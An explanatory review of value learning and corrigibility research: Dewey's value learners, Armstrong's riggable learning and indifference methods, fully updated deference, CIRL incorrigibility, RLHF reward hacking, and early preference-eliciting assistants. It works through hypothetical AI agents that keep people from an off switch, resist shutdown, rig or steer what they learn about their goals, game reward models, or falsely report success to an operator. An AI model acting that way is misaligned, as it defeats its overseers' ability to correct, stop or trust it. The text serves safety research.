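Looking is worth 0.9 and flying off at once is worth 0.5, so the drone looks. If it used its present probabilities to judge every future, it would never look. It would value looking first at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, because it would consider even a delivery to the place where it had just seen her only half likely to be right.

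This is Good's theorem applied to uncertainty about utility functions instead of facts about the world, and it has the same limits. Once the drone is more than 90% sure where the user is, looking lowers its expected utility. If its camera is right only 55% of the time, looking has an expected utility of 0.45, which is less than the drone would get by guessing.

The bracket in the formula has a single value for each history, so it is itself a utility function over histories. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer with an unusual utility function. As an earlier section explained, no single function of outcomes can represent the uncertainty of an agent that can still learn. A function of whole histories can, because the history includes what the agent learned. Dewey's designers still have to write something in advance, but it is a rule for finding the goal rather than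 the goal itself.

### Bostrom's version and the problem of scale

Bostrom restated the formula in 2014 with two changes. His agent picks the action with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w | E, y) × [ Σ_U P(U meets the criterion | w) × U(w) ],

where w is a possible world and E is all the agent's evidence. Scoring worlds instead of histories lets the agent care about things it will never observe. A drone that leaves a parcel on a doorstep and flies away has the same history whether the customer or a thief picks it up, so a function of its history must give both cases the same score.

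Bostrom also made explicit the standard that decides which utility function is right, and called it the value criterion. The goal in the sealed envelope is one example. Such a criterion remains hard to specify in detail, as Petersen objected and Bostrom acknowledged. Bostrom called the procedure "wildly computationally intractable" because it considers every possible world separately, and said that a real AI would have to use shortcuts.

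The scores also have to share a scale, a less obvious difficulty that Bostrom mentions in an endnote. Multiplying a utility function by 100 leaves its ranking of outcomes unchanged but makes it count 100 times as much in the average. Suppose the drone is 90% sure that Home is right, but Work gives 100 points for a correct delivery and Home gives 1. Flying to the office is then worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and flying to her home only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the drone flies to the office. The designers couldn't learn from the user's behaviour that 100 was the wrong number, because a user whose utility function is Work would make the same choices whether it gave 1 point or 100.

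In the discussion under *Superintelligence 21*, one participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group objected to any averaging. The participant argued that people who infer someone's goal usually assume the most likely one and ignore the rest, and that an agent that tries to serve every candidate will do a little for each and not enough for any. This can happen, but acting on the most likely function has worse effects in the cases considered so far. The robot with the garage full of letters would throw them out, since its owner probably doesn't want them. A drone that was 51% sure of Home would treat it as certain and have no reason to look.

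### What the designers still have to supply

Dewey proposed value learners, agents that could learn any utility function if people gave them an idea of what counts as evidence about it. Another member of the reading group asked why anyone should expect to produce a pool of candidate functions that includes an adequate one. If every function in the drone's pool scores only where the parcel lands, no amount of evidence will teach the drone to avoid waking the baby. A larger pool makes it more likely that some function is adequate, but the designers then have to give sensible starting probabilities to far more functions.

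The same reader doubted that anyone could fully specify how to weigh the evidence, since P₂ must give the probability of each utility function for every possible history. Everitt and Hutter list this as the main drawback of value learning when they compare the designs. Designers need to specify nothing beyond the reward for a reinforcement learner and one utility function for a utility agent, but for a value learner they need to specify the probability of every utility function given every observation. Whether the agent is easy to control and avoids wireheading depends on how they specify these probabilities. Dewey claimed that such an agent could not shift its own probabilities to suit itself, but later writers disputed this.

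P₂ also has to contain a theory of how people behave. Suppose the user of the drone sends the message "home" and the drone starts out undecided. A user who wants the parcel at home sends this message with probability 0.95. If a user who wants it at work would send it by mistake only 2% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.98,

and the drone flies straight to her home. But perhaps the app fills in "home" automatically, and half the users who want a delivery at work forget to change it. The same message then raises the probability of Home only to about 0.66, and the drone should look first. The right response depends on how its user makes decisions and mistakes, and Dewey's formula contains no person who does either. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does, because it assumes that people act to obtain some reward. Everitt and Hutter list it among the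 concrete proposals for value learning, and call Dewey's and Bostrom's own suggestions "speculative or vague".

### Hibbard's happy humans

Ten years before Dewey, Bill Hibbard proposed shaping what machines value, because he thought laws for robots, like those in Isaac Asimov's stories, were inevitably ambiguous. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, suggested first training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce the machine behaviour that caused it. He warned against reducing human happiness to a single number such as the average, which a machine could raise by letting unhappy people die.

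Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In a 2006 mailing-list exchange with Hibbard, he imagined training an AI with pictures of smiling people as good examples and dogs, cats, cars and boats as bad ones. If the AI later encountered smiley faces, it could easily tell them from people, but the training pictures wouldn't settle whether they belong with the good examples. Hibbard answered that there is a broad consensus about what is human, and that an intelligent machine would learn that consensus if its designers reinforced it for agreeing with people. By then he had also given up hard-wiring and wanted the machine to keep learning what happiness looks like. Yudkowsky returned to the original proposal in his essay *Magical Categories*.

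Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admitted to a different mistake: the AI would get the most reinforcement by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He cited Dewey's paper for the general problem and said that his admission made the argument about smiley faces moot.

Dewey's formula helps more with the error Hibbard admitted than with the one he denied. Like the Friendly AI of 2001, a value learner gains nothing from a smile it produces by altering someone's brain, as long as P₂ accounts for where the smile came from. But a utility function that counts happy people and one that counts smiley faces fit Yudkowsky's training pictures equally well, so a value learner has to keep both in its pool.

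Differences in scale between utility functions make this worse. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that only happy people count and 1% sure that only smiley faces do, and it can use its resources to support either 10 billion happy people or 10²⁰ smiley faces. If each function gives one point for each thing it counts, the expected score is about 10¹⁰ for people and 0.01 × 10²⁰ = 10¹⁸ for smiley faces, so the AI makes smiley faces. It could ask its designers first, but an answer would raise its expected score by only about one part in a hundred million. Even a slight delay might not be worth that gain, so the AI has almost no reason to ask despite being uncertain about its goal.

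### Noticing what the training data leave open

Nate Soares made this kind of ambiguity a research problem in *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015). Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in a video, but people can train a system to recognise them from labelled examples. *The Value Learning Problem* suggests that designers might train a system to recognise good outcomes in the same way. The paper was the last of six reports that MIRI's *New report* describes as motivating the institute's research agenda. Soares doesn't cite Dewey, and he starts from labelled outcomes instead of a pool of utility functions.

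Soares illustrates the danger with an old parable about a program that learned to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well on the original photographs but failed on new ones. All the original tank photographs came from a cloudy day and all the others from a sunny one, so the program had learned to detect brightness. A system that learned values from examples of happy people and of pointless suffering could make the same kind of mistake and learn to value human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness. Its trainers would probably not have thought to include examples of happy-looking puppets labelled as worthless.

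Soares therefore wants the system to notice when outcomes differ in a way that might matter but that its training data don't cover, and to ask its operators about it. He calls this ambiguity identification and expects it to be hard. A system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about elevation, and the programmers might lose interest before it asks whether the people need brains. A value learner could rank these questions by how much each answer is worth to it, but only if its pool of utility functions already makes brains more likely to matter than wind.

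In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues looked for existing methods that might help. In active learning, a program keeps every hypothesis that fits its data and asks about an example on which they disagree. In the tank example, it would ask for the label of a picture of a tank in sunshine, and the answer would eliminate the hypothesis about brightness. But most of these methods assume that the hypotheses are simple or that new cases resemble the old ones. Another method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, which isn't good enough if a single mistake could be a disaster.

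A system that understood people might not need to ask about brains. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that you can be confident a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if the stranger has never encountered one, because you can infer it from other things the stranger values, such as health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines do the same. If they see someone getting a flu vaccine, they should infer that she wants to avoid flu, not that she enjoys being vaccinated. A utility function alone can't represent this, because it records how much she values each outcome but not why. The approach works best for values that serve other values. It leaves open what a machine should do for someone who wants to smoke only because he believes it is harmless.

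Soares also considers designing the system to model its operator and pursue what they intend, and regards IRL as one form of this. He warns that a person's preferences are not always about what they will observe. Suppose an operator asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. An operator who believed the report might prefer the resulting life, but would be horrified to learn the truth.

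The system's model of the world may also change. In another of Soares's examples, programmers train a system to make diamond by labelling outcomes according to their carbon atoms. The system then adopts a theory of physics in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If it no longer finds any carbon atoms in its model, it will be indifferent between almost all outcomes. To avoid this, it needs some way to work out that the labels referred to nuclei with six protons.

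Asking operators has limits too. Suppose the system needs to identify which moral arguments are valid, so that it can predict what its operators would think after hearing them. If it finds an invalid but extremely persuasive argument and asks an operator to judge it, the operator will probably call it valid, because hearing the argument distorts the judgment the system is asking for.

### Learned reward models in 2026

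Developers now train language models on a learned substitute for a utility function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the learned reward as only a surrogate for the utility that people care about. The language model may learn to write repetitive or overlong answers that score well but that people dislike, which is called reward hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that ordinary reward models can't indicate when a prediction is unreliable. This makes reward hacking more likely, because training leads the language model to produce responses unlike any that the reward model has learned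 from.

According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common way to measure this uncertainty is to train several reward models with different random starting points and see how much they disagree. Such an ensemble resembles a very small version of Dewey's pool. Suppose three reward models score one response 9, 9 and 0, and another 5, 5 and 5. On average the uneven response wins, by 6 to 5. A pessimistic rule that goes by the lowest score prefers the even one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) cites evidence that pessimistic rules reduce reward hacking, and it derives an effective reward that takes the uncertainty into account. Its pessimistic form is

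−β log (the average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is the score from each reward model. As β gets smaller, the result moves from the average score towards the lowest one. With β = 1, the uneven response gets about 1.1 and the even one still gets 5.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever the agent's estimates disagree with each other or human raters differ widely. This cut reward hacking by 93.6% in simple simulated grid worlds. According to the paper, earlier methods modelled uncertainty about people's preferences while learning the reward, then discarded it when training the agent.

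Pessimistic scores and discounts keep some of that information, but they reduce it to one number per response before the language model learns from it. The trained model therefore avoids responses on which the reward models disagree, but it gains nothing by finding out which reward model is right. It may learn to ask its user a question if the reward models score questions highly. Dewey's drone, by contrast, looks for its user because what it sees will change which utility function it tries to satisfy.

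## Can an agent that learns its values steer what it learns, or stop listening?

Dewey's drone changes its goal according to what it sees, but it also decides where to look. If one goal is easier to achieve than another, the drone might look only where it expects to find evidence for the easier one. Dewey replied in a footnote that an agent obeying the rules of probability cannot purposefully raise the probability of a utility function. As with Ramsey's curve, evidence may move the probability up or down, but the agent can't expect it to rise on average.

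This holds when the agent cannot affect the thing it is unsure about. For example, choosing which forecast to read cannot make rain more likely. Pressing a switch, however, can make it more likely that a lamp is on, without breaking any rule of probability. Dewey's footnote is therefore right if the agent cannot affect which utility function is correct, and wrong if it can.

### A robot that can write its own instructions

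Suppose a garden robot has one afternoon to work, and its owner is equally likely to want weeds pulled or truffles found. The robot could pull ten weeds or find one truffle. One possible utility function gives a point per weed, and the other gives a point per truffle. The owner will write the task on a card by the door, but the robot could get to the card first.

If the designers have defined the right function as the one named on the card, waiting for the owner has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. The robot gets 10 if it writes "weeds" on the card itself, so it does. Under the designers' definition, this makes weeding the right goal, so the robot has not deceived itself.

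If the card is only evidence of what the owner wants, the robot learns nothing from a card it wrote itself. It would still think weeds and truffles equally likely, and its best plan would be to pull weeds, with an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

| What the robot does | Expected score if the card defines the goal | Expected score if the card is evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waits for the owner to write | 5.5 | 5.5 |
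| Writes "weeds" itself | 10 | 5 |

The robot that treats the card as evidence prefers to leave it alone, though only by half a point. If waiting lost it more than half a point, it would start weeding without an answer, but it would still gain nothing by forging one. Yudkowsky was concerned with the same difference in 2001, when he warned about supergoals that are really proxies for whatever adjusts them.

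Dewey's formula permits both robots. The designers choose P₂, the rule that gives each utility function a probability for each history, and nothing in the formula stops them from choosing one that trusts forged cards. The footnote amounts to a condition that P₂ has to meet. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum commentary on Dewey's paper, tests whether a design meets it by asking if the agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrites people's brains. The commentary proposes having the agent predict changes in its goal with a model that leaves out the agent's own influence on them. It concedes that this is "a sort of weird doublethink", since the agent would be ignoring effects it can otherwise foresee.

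A true utility function that nothing the AI does can affect is the safer option, but it is harder to build. A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* pointed out that defining one would take a very mature AI. For a young AI, it is much easier to point to an input field that the programmers control, but the AI can affect that field.

### Cake or death

The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong worked through the problem in a 2012 post, *Cake, or death!* An agent assigns equal probability to two utility functions. One gives a point for each cake it bakes, and the other gives a point for each death it causes. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer which function is correct. Asking doesn't reduce its score, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

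An agent that judged its future by its present values would give half a point to each cake and each death. Asking would lead to one cake or three deaths with equal probability, so it would be worth (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1. Causing three deaths without asking would be worth 1.5, so the agent would not ask. With Dewey's formula, the agent judges each outcome by the values it would have after asking, so asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and the agent asks.

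But the formula does not prevent a subtler failure. Suppose the agent works out that the programmer would answer "cake". It should conclude at once that cake is right. However, if its probabilities change only when it hears an answer, they stay at one half until it asks. Asking would lead to a single cake, worth 1, while causing three deaths in ignorance still scores 1.5, so the agent avoids asking even though it already knows the answer. If cakes were the easy option, it would be eager to ask and would give up some utility to get the confirmation.

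Armstrong concluded that no action should let the agent predictably change its probabilities. For every utility function u and every action a,

expected later probability of u, given a = present probability of u.

The agent can still learn under this rule. Asking may move the probability of cake from one half to 0 or 1, if the agent thinks those two results are equally likely. A commenter noticed that the problem disappears if a "possible world" includes what the programmer would say if asked, as well as what actually happens. An agent that knows the answer would be "cake" is then in a cake world whether or not it asks.

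An agent that breaks the rule can steer what it learns in many ways. In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, it can ask one of a hundred Happy Harrys, who will say "cake", or the only Gory Gertrude, who will say "death", so it chooses its values by choosing whom to ask. In his 2015 paper, Armstrong adds that an agent could ask leading questions or wait until people are tired. It could also present whichever example gets the response it wants, since people tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it.

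### Steering without changing the odds

The 2015 paper also shows that the rule from 2012 is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and only one of the other. It does not yet know whether cakes or deaths are the easy option, but it will find out before it acts. It expects to do whichever is easy, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks a reliable source, the source will tell it that the right option is the hard one. It would then expect only 1, so it avoids asking.

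Yet the probability that cake is right is one half whether or not it asks, because nothing in the example favours cakes over deaths. What changes is the connection between being right and being easy. Armstrong therefore extended the rule to probabilities that are conditional on any fact h:

expected later probability of u given h, if the agent does a = present probability of u given h.

An agent that obeys this rule and knows what the source would tell it must already believe that, if cakes are easy, they are wrong. It therefore gains nothing from silence. Armstrong thought that this rule, together with a formula like Dewey's, described an agent with no motive to manipulate its own learning. But he did not know how to build such an agent, and he suspected that the rule might be too strong to be useful.

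In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) turned these examples into a general theory. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win for its own side. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions. Each still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

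Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has the same average reward function as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The agent behaves the same way under both because its behaviour depends only on that average. This offers limited reassurance, because the theorem also covers the chess player that loses on purpose. Even a process the agent cannot influence can contain reward functions that nobody intended.

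An agent with a riggable learning process may choose an action that is certain to be worse by every reward function it is considering. Take a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Being a banker yields 10 and being a doctor yields 1. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing the parent. Now add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that yields 9 and asking the father yields 1, although both reward functions penalize asking her. The paper proves that every riggable process is open to this kind of loss under some relabeling of its reward functions. An agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice.

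The paper proposes fixing a riggable learning process by defining the agent's goal through a counterfactual. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. Forging a note would not change the goal if the agent were instead told to maximize the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid, where the agent could visit a parent before collecting money (10 points for a banker) or a stethoscope (1 point for a doctor). Each move subtracted 0.1 points. The counterfactual agent's goal was the career the mother would name if the agent went straight to her, and the experimenters treated her answer as correct.

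| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | True score | Counterfactual learner | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Each independently, with even odds | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
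| The same as each other, with even odds | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner can predict that answer, but it stays formally undecided by not asking. It scores 4.9 by its own measure.

The paper acknowledges that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the counterfactual repair uninfluenceable, its designers therefore have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". If they get any of this wrong, they will have deliberately left no way for anyone, including themselves, to correct it.

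### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong's other approach lets people change the agent's goal directly and removes its reasons to care. In *Proper value learning through indifference*, a post from 2014, he imagines a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If someone else offers to give £9 to the malaria charity, the donor loses nothing by giving the £10 to Oxfam. Similarly, a designer can compensate an agent in utility for a change of goal. When the goal changes from u to v, the agent's score becomes

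v − E(v, if the change happens) + E(u, if it does not),

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. E stands for the agent's expected score at the time of the change.

Suppose the owner switches the garden robot from weeds to truffles before it has done any work. The robot expects to find one truffle, so its score is 1 − 1 + 10 = 10 on average. It would have got the same score by weeding, so it gains nothing by blocking or causing the change. Armstrong gives "if it does not" a definite meaning by sending the instruction through a device that has a tiny chance of permanently blocking it. He proves that such an agent pursues only u until the change and only v afterwards.

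The robot therefore takes no interest in its future goal. Even if it knew that it would be looking for truffles tomorrow, it would dig up the truffle bed today to reach one more weed. Armstrong calls this a feature of the method, but concedes that it may be undesirable. The robot also has no wish to learn what its owner wants, and Soares and colleagues observed in their 2015 corrigibility paper that it may have no reason to preserve the mechanism that updates its values. A commenter on the 2014 post objected that this was hardly value learning, since the AI just lets people impose values on it, and a saboteur could do the same. The reply was that the AI is indifferent only to changes that meet conditions its designers have specified, and resists all others. If the designers chose those conditions badly, the AI would still allow bad changes.

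*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists indifference and uncertainty as ways to counter an agent's drive to preserve itself. Indifference might last longer, because the compensation it relies on works just as well for an agent that knows everything about its goal, whereas uncertainty disappears as the agent learns.

### When people have nothing left to teach

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains the appeal of uncertainty with a version of Bostrom's envelope, which contains the AI's goal. The AI guesses that the goal is to make paperclips, but stops making them when its owner says the guess is wrong, because the owner knows something about the envelope that the AI does not. Yudkowsky's objection starts from the possibility that the AI could find this out for itself.

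He sets out the argument in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, using three candidate utility functions. As a numerical example, suppose an AI is managing a valley and thinks the inhabitants want a forest, a lake or farmland. After it starts planting trees, it sees people walking towards its off switch and concludes that the forest was a mistake, and that a lake and farmland are now equally likely to be right. It could build half of each, which would score 4 either way. The people know which they want, and if the AI shut down, they would reach a score of 6 on their own. Shutting down scores higher than the compromise, so the AI seems willing to defer even to people less capable than itself.

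But it could also keep the people away from the switch, watch them until it knows whether they want a lake or farmland, and then build that better than they could, for a score of 9. This beats shutting down, which scores 6, and it doesn't need to be sure that watching will work. If q is its chance of finding out what they want, and it otherwise falls back on the compromise, avoiding the switch is worth 9q + 4(1 − q), which is more than 6 whenever q is above 0.4.

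The AI therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain, because it expects to become certain later. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI will behave as if it had already learned everything it could. It averages over any remaining doubt, so it acts like an AI with one fixed utility function. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its learning rule.

According to Arbital, a designer can't prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn from watching people. The AI was willing to shut down because it expected people to build a lake if they wanted a lake and farmland if they wanted farmland. In that case, the AI could learn which is right by watching them. If people would do the same thing in both cases, it must suit both goals about equally well, and the AI could probably do something of that kind better than they could.

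### A sign error

The valley AI stopped deferring because it could learn the answer, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes robots that stop deferring because of a programming mistake. In one example, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows the fact that determines which, and the human can recommend an act. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus for a minus, so the outcome worth −50 appears to be worth 54.

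The faulty robot is unsure about the hidden fact, and it treats the human's recommendation as evidence about it. But it prefers the risky act in both cases, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. No advice can change its mind. It loses 50 in 5% of all games, so even if the human always gives ideal advice, the average result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05.

An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to do worse by shutting down. Carey notes that a mistaken prior would cause the same problem after a trivial change to the example. The robot has to be uncertain about what its designers got wrong, so they would have to anticipate the error.

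If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human has a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But when there is a way round the state in which the switch works, the faulty robot takes it. Carey tries two patches:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down when told to, but robots without the fault then shut themselves down as well, and nobody gains anything.
- A simple version of Armstrong's indifference compensates the robot for what it loses once it has reached the switch. If avoiding the switch costs a little, the robot accepts shutdown. If avoiding it brings a small benefit, perhaps because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else, the robot avoids it.

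The off-switch game's theorem does not cover these robots, because it assumes that the robot correctly infers what the human wants. Carey argues that a shutdown button exists for cases where such assumptions have failed. It should depend on one small module that programmers can verify, and should work even if the rest of the system has serious errors.

A robot can also become impossible to correct without a bug and well short of certainty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. For the first shape, both remaining blocks go at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person simply builds, without trying to tell it anything. Suppose it starts out 75% sure of the second shape, but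 the person wants the first and puts a block at the side. Someone building the second shape would do that half the time, so the probability of the first shape rises only to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

The robot therefore puts the last block on top, which completes the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have put the last one at the side and still completed the wrong shape. Once the robot's confidence in the wrong shape is above two thirds, the person can't stop it at this stage.

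Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects the person to choose informative moves. Someone who wanted the second shape could have signalled this by building on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the first shape and acts accordingly. They prove that this works in a class of tasks where people can signal every goal without giving up any value. But it relies on people choosing moves that signal their goals. A person who wanted the second shape but happened to put a block at the side first would mislead this robot completely. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such robots nevertheless give people more control, because the robots respond more strongly to what people do.

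### Should an agent that has learned everything still defer?

One reply to Yudkowsky accepts his argument but denies that it describes a problem. If the people in the valley really want either a lake or farmland, they also do better when the AI avoids the switch, because they get what they want at a score of 9 instead of 6. An AI that knows what people want and can provide it has no reason to let them stop it by mistake. A contributor to the forum discussion *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is information to gain, but does not find fully updated deference a very compelling objection. Arbital accepts the conditional part of this reply, that if designers knew how to write a learning rule that reliably ended at the right values, they could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked.

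The reply therefore depends on the rule being right. Suppose the inhabitants of the valley want a town, which is not among the AI's candidates. The AI will interpret everything they do as a sign that they want a lake or farmland, settle on one of them, and flood the valley or plough it. It will give itself a score of 9. The result can be just as bad if the list is complete but the AI misjudges how people's behaviour reflects what they want. People watching the AI become confident can't easily tell whether it has learned the truth or only eliminated the other candidates on its list.

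Asking more questions may not reveal the error. In Arbital's version of the tank story, the pictures with tanks are the sunny ones. A program that has mistaken brightness for tanks might ask its user about blank images of medium brightness. The user, who doesn't know what the questions are meant to test, answers that they aren't tanks. The program concludes that only very bright pictures count, and each answer increases its confidence in the wrong idea. An agent that rewrites itself could even lose a hypothesis it once had. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that such an agent may discard concepts like consent or deception if they do not help it earn reward. It would then treat people's corrections about those things as noise.

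How much this matters depends on how likely the designers are to be wrong. As in the programmer's argument to Aileen, wrongly ignoring a shutdown can do far more harm than wrongly obeying one, so even a 5% chance of a serious mistake may make the designers want a working switch. An AI that assigns zero probability to the mistake considers only the harm from obeying.

If the designers gave the AI their own 5% doubt in a form it could represent, the AI would investigate that doubt as one more hypothesis and then trust its own conclusion again. Yudkowsky thinks the AI would need to believe something stranger, that its reasoning about its goal will come out wrong however much it learns, and that shutting down is the only exception. He compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, who predicts people's choices very well, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities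 he chooses. Some unusual decision theories can represent the man's situation, but Yudkowsky does not know whether any of them would produce an AI that accepts shutdown.

Other researchers have looked for a basis for deference besides uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as an assistance game in which the human's message to the robot includes whether to shut down. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank any amount of another. If obeying a shutdown command had that priority, the robot's reason to obey would not weaken as it learned, but the designers would have to be right about what counts as a command.

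## Had AI researchers already built assistants that were unsure what their users wanted?

From the late 1990s, other AI researchers designed assistants that assigned probabilities to a user's possible goals and weighed the benefit of helping against the harm of a mistake. They were trying to fix software that acted on wrong guesses about what its users wanted and got in their way, while Yudkowsky and Armstrong worried about machines that might one day resist their owners. These researchers worked mostly without reference to Friendly AI, and some of them started before it existed.

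### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz (1999) described LookOut, a program he had developed at Microsoft to work inside the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut used its text to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. The estimate came from a classifier trained on about 1,000 earlier messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted help, or do nothing.

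The choice depends on how good each response is when the user wants help and when the user doesn't. Horvitz puts these utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose they are as follows, with p as the probability that the user wants help:

| Response | User wants help | User does not | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 1 − 0.5p |

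LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and act when it is higher. Each threshold is the probability at which two responses have the same expected utility. If LookOut could not ask, there would be a single threshold between doing nothing and acting:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit).

The harm is how much worse acting is than doing nothing when the user doesn't want help, and the benefit is how much better it is when the user does. Here, p* is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds.

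Horvitz directly assigns a utility to asking, but in this example a value-of-information calculation gives the same figure. A truthful answer lets LookOut respond correctly, which is worth 1 in either case, and the interruption subtracts 0.1.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar window covers less of what the user is reading. If this raises the utility of acting wrongly from 0 to 0.5, LookOut should act once p is above 0.8. A user in a hurry loses more when LookOut fails to help. If this lowers the utility of wrongly doing nothing from 0.5 to 0, LookOut should start asking once p is above 0.1 instead of 0.2. Users could set the utilities themselves, or just the two thresholds.

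LookOut was also designed to make its mistakes less annoying. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. It waited before offering help, because Horvitz had found that people wanted time to read a message first, and more time for longer messages. It kept learning from the messages that led users to open their calendars. LookOut was a working program, and Microsoft's page on the paper includes a 1998 television commercial in which Horvitz demonstrates it.

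### When is a question worth asking?

LookOut modeled uncertainty about whether its user had one particular goal, but it took the utilities as given. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) treated the utilities themselves as unknown. Its example was advising pregnant women about testing for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Both available tests increased the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depended on how a woman felt about the possible outcomes. Doctors had tended to use one set of utilities for everyone, which led them to recommend testing for all women over 35.

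The standard way to measure someone's utilities is to offer them gambles. The best outcome counts as 1 and the worst as 0. If a woman is indifferent between getting some outcome for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, the first outcome has a utility of 0.8 for her. Finding this point takes several questions per outcome, and the medical model had 108 outcomes. People find the questions hard and tiring.

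Chajewska and colleagues' program therefore starts with the range of utility functions found in earlier patients, and then repeats three steps:

1. It finds the best strategy given what it knows about the patient so far.
2. It estimates how much she would lose, on average, by following this strategy instead of the one that is really best for her.
3. If the expected loss is small enough, it stops and recommends the strategy. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest value of information and updates its probabilities.

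They tested the program on the recorded utilities of 51 women, using four fifths of the records to set the starting probabilities and the rest to supply the answers. With a loose limit on the expected loss, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and its advice fell short of the best strategy by an average of 0.01 to 0.04. With a stricter limit, it needed an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average shortfall was at most 0.015. Because the answers came from records, the test did not measure how well the program would handle patients who contradicted themselves.

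A question can also take more effort than it is worth. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) gives each question a penalty for that effort and counts it as worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the penalty. He also shows that judging questions one at a time can go wrong.

In his example, six prizes stand in a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones, but the system doesn't know which two. Those two are worth about 0.95 each to her, and the others about 0.05 each. The system can give her a coin toss between any two neighbouring prizes, or a seventh prize worth about 0.75. Without more information, the seventh prize is best.

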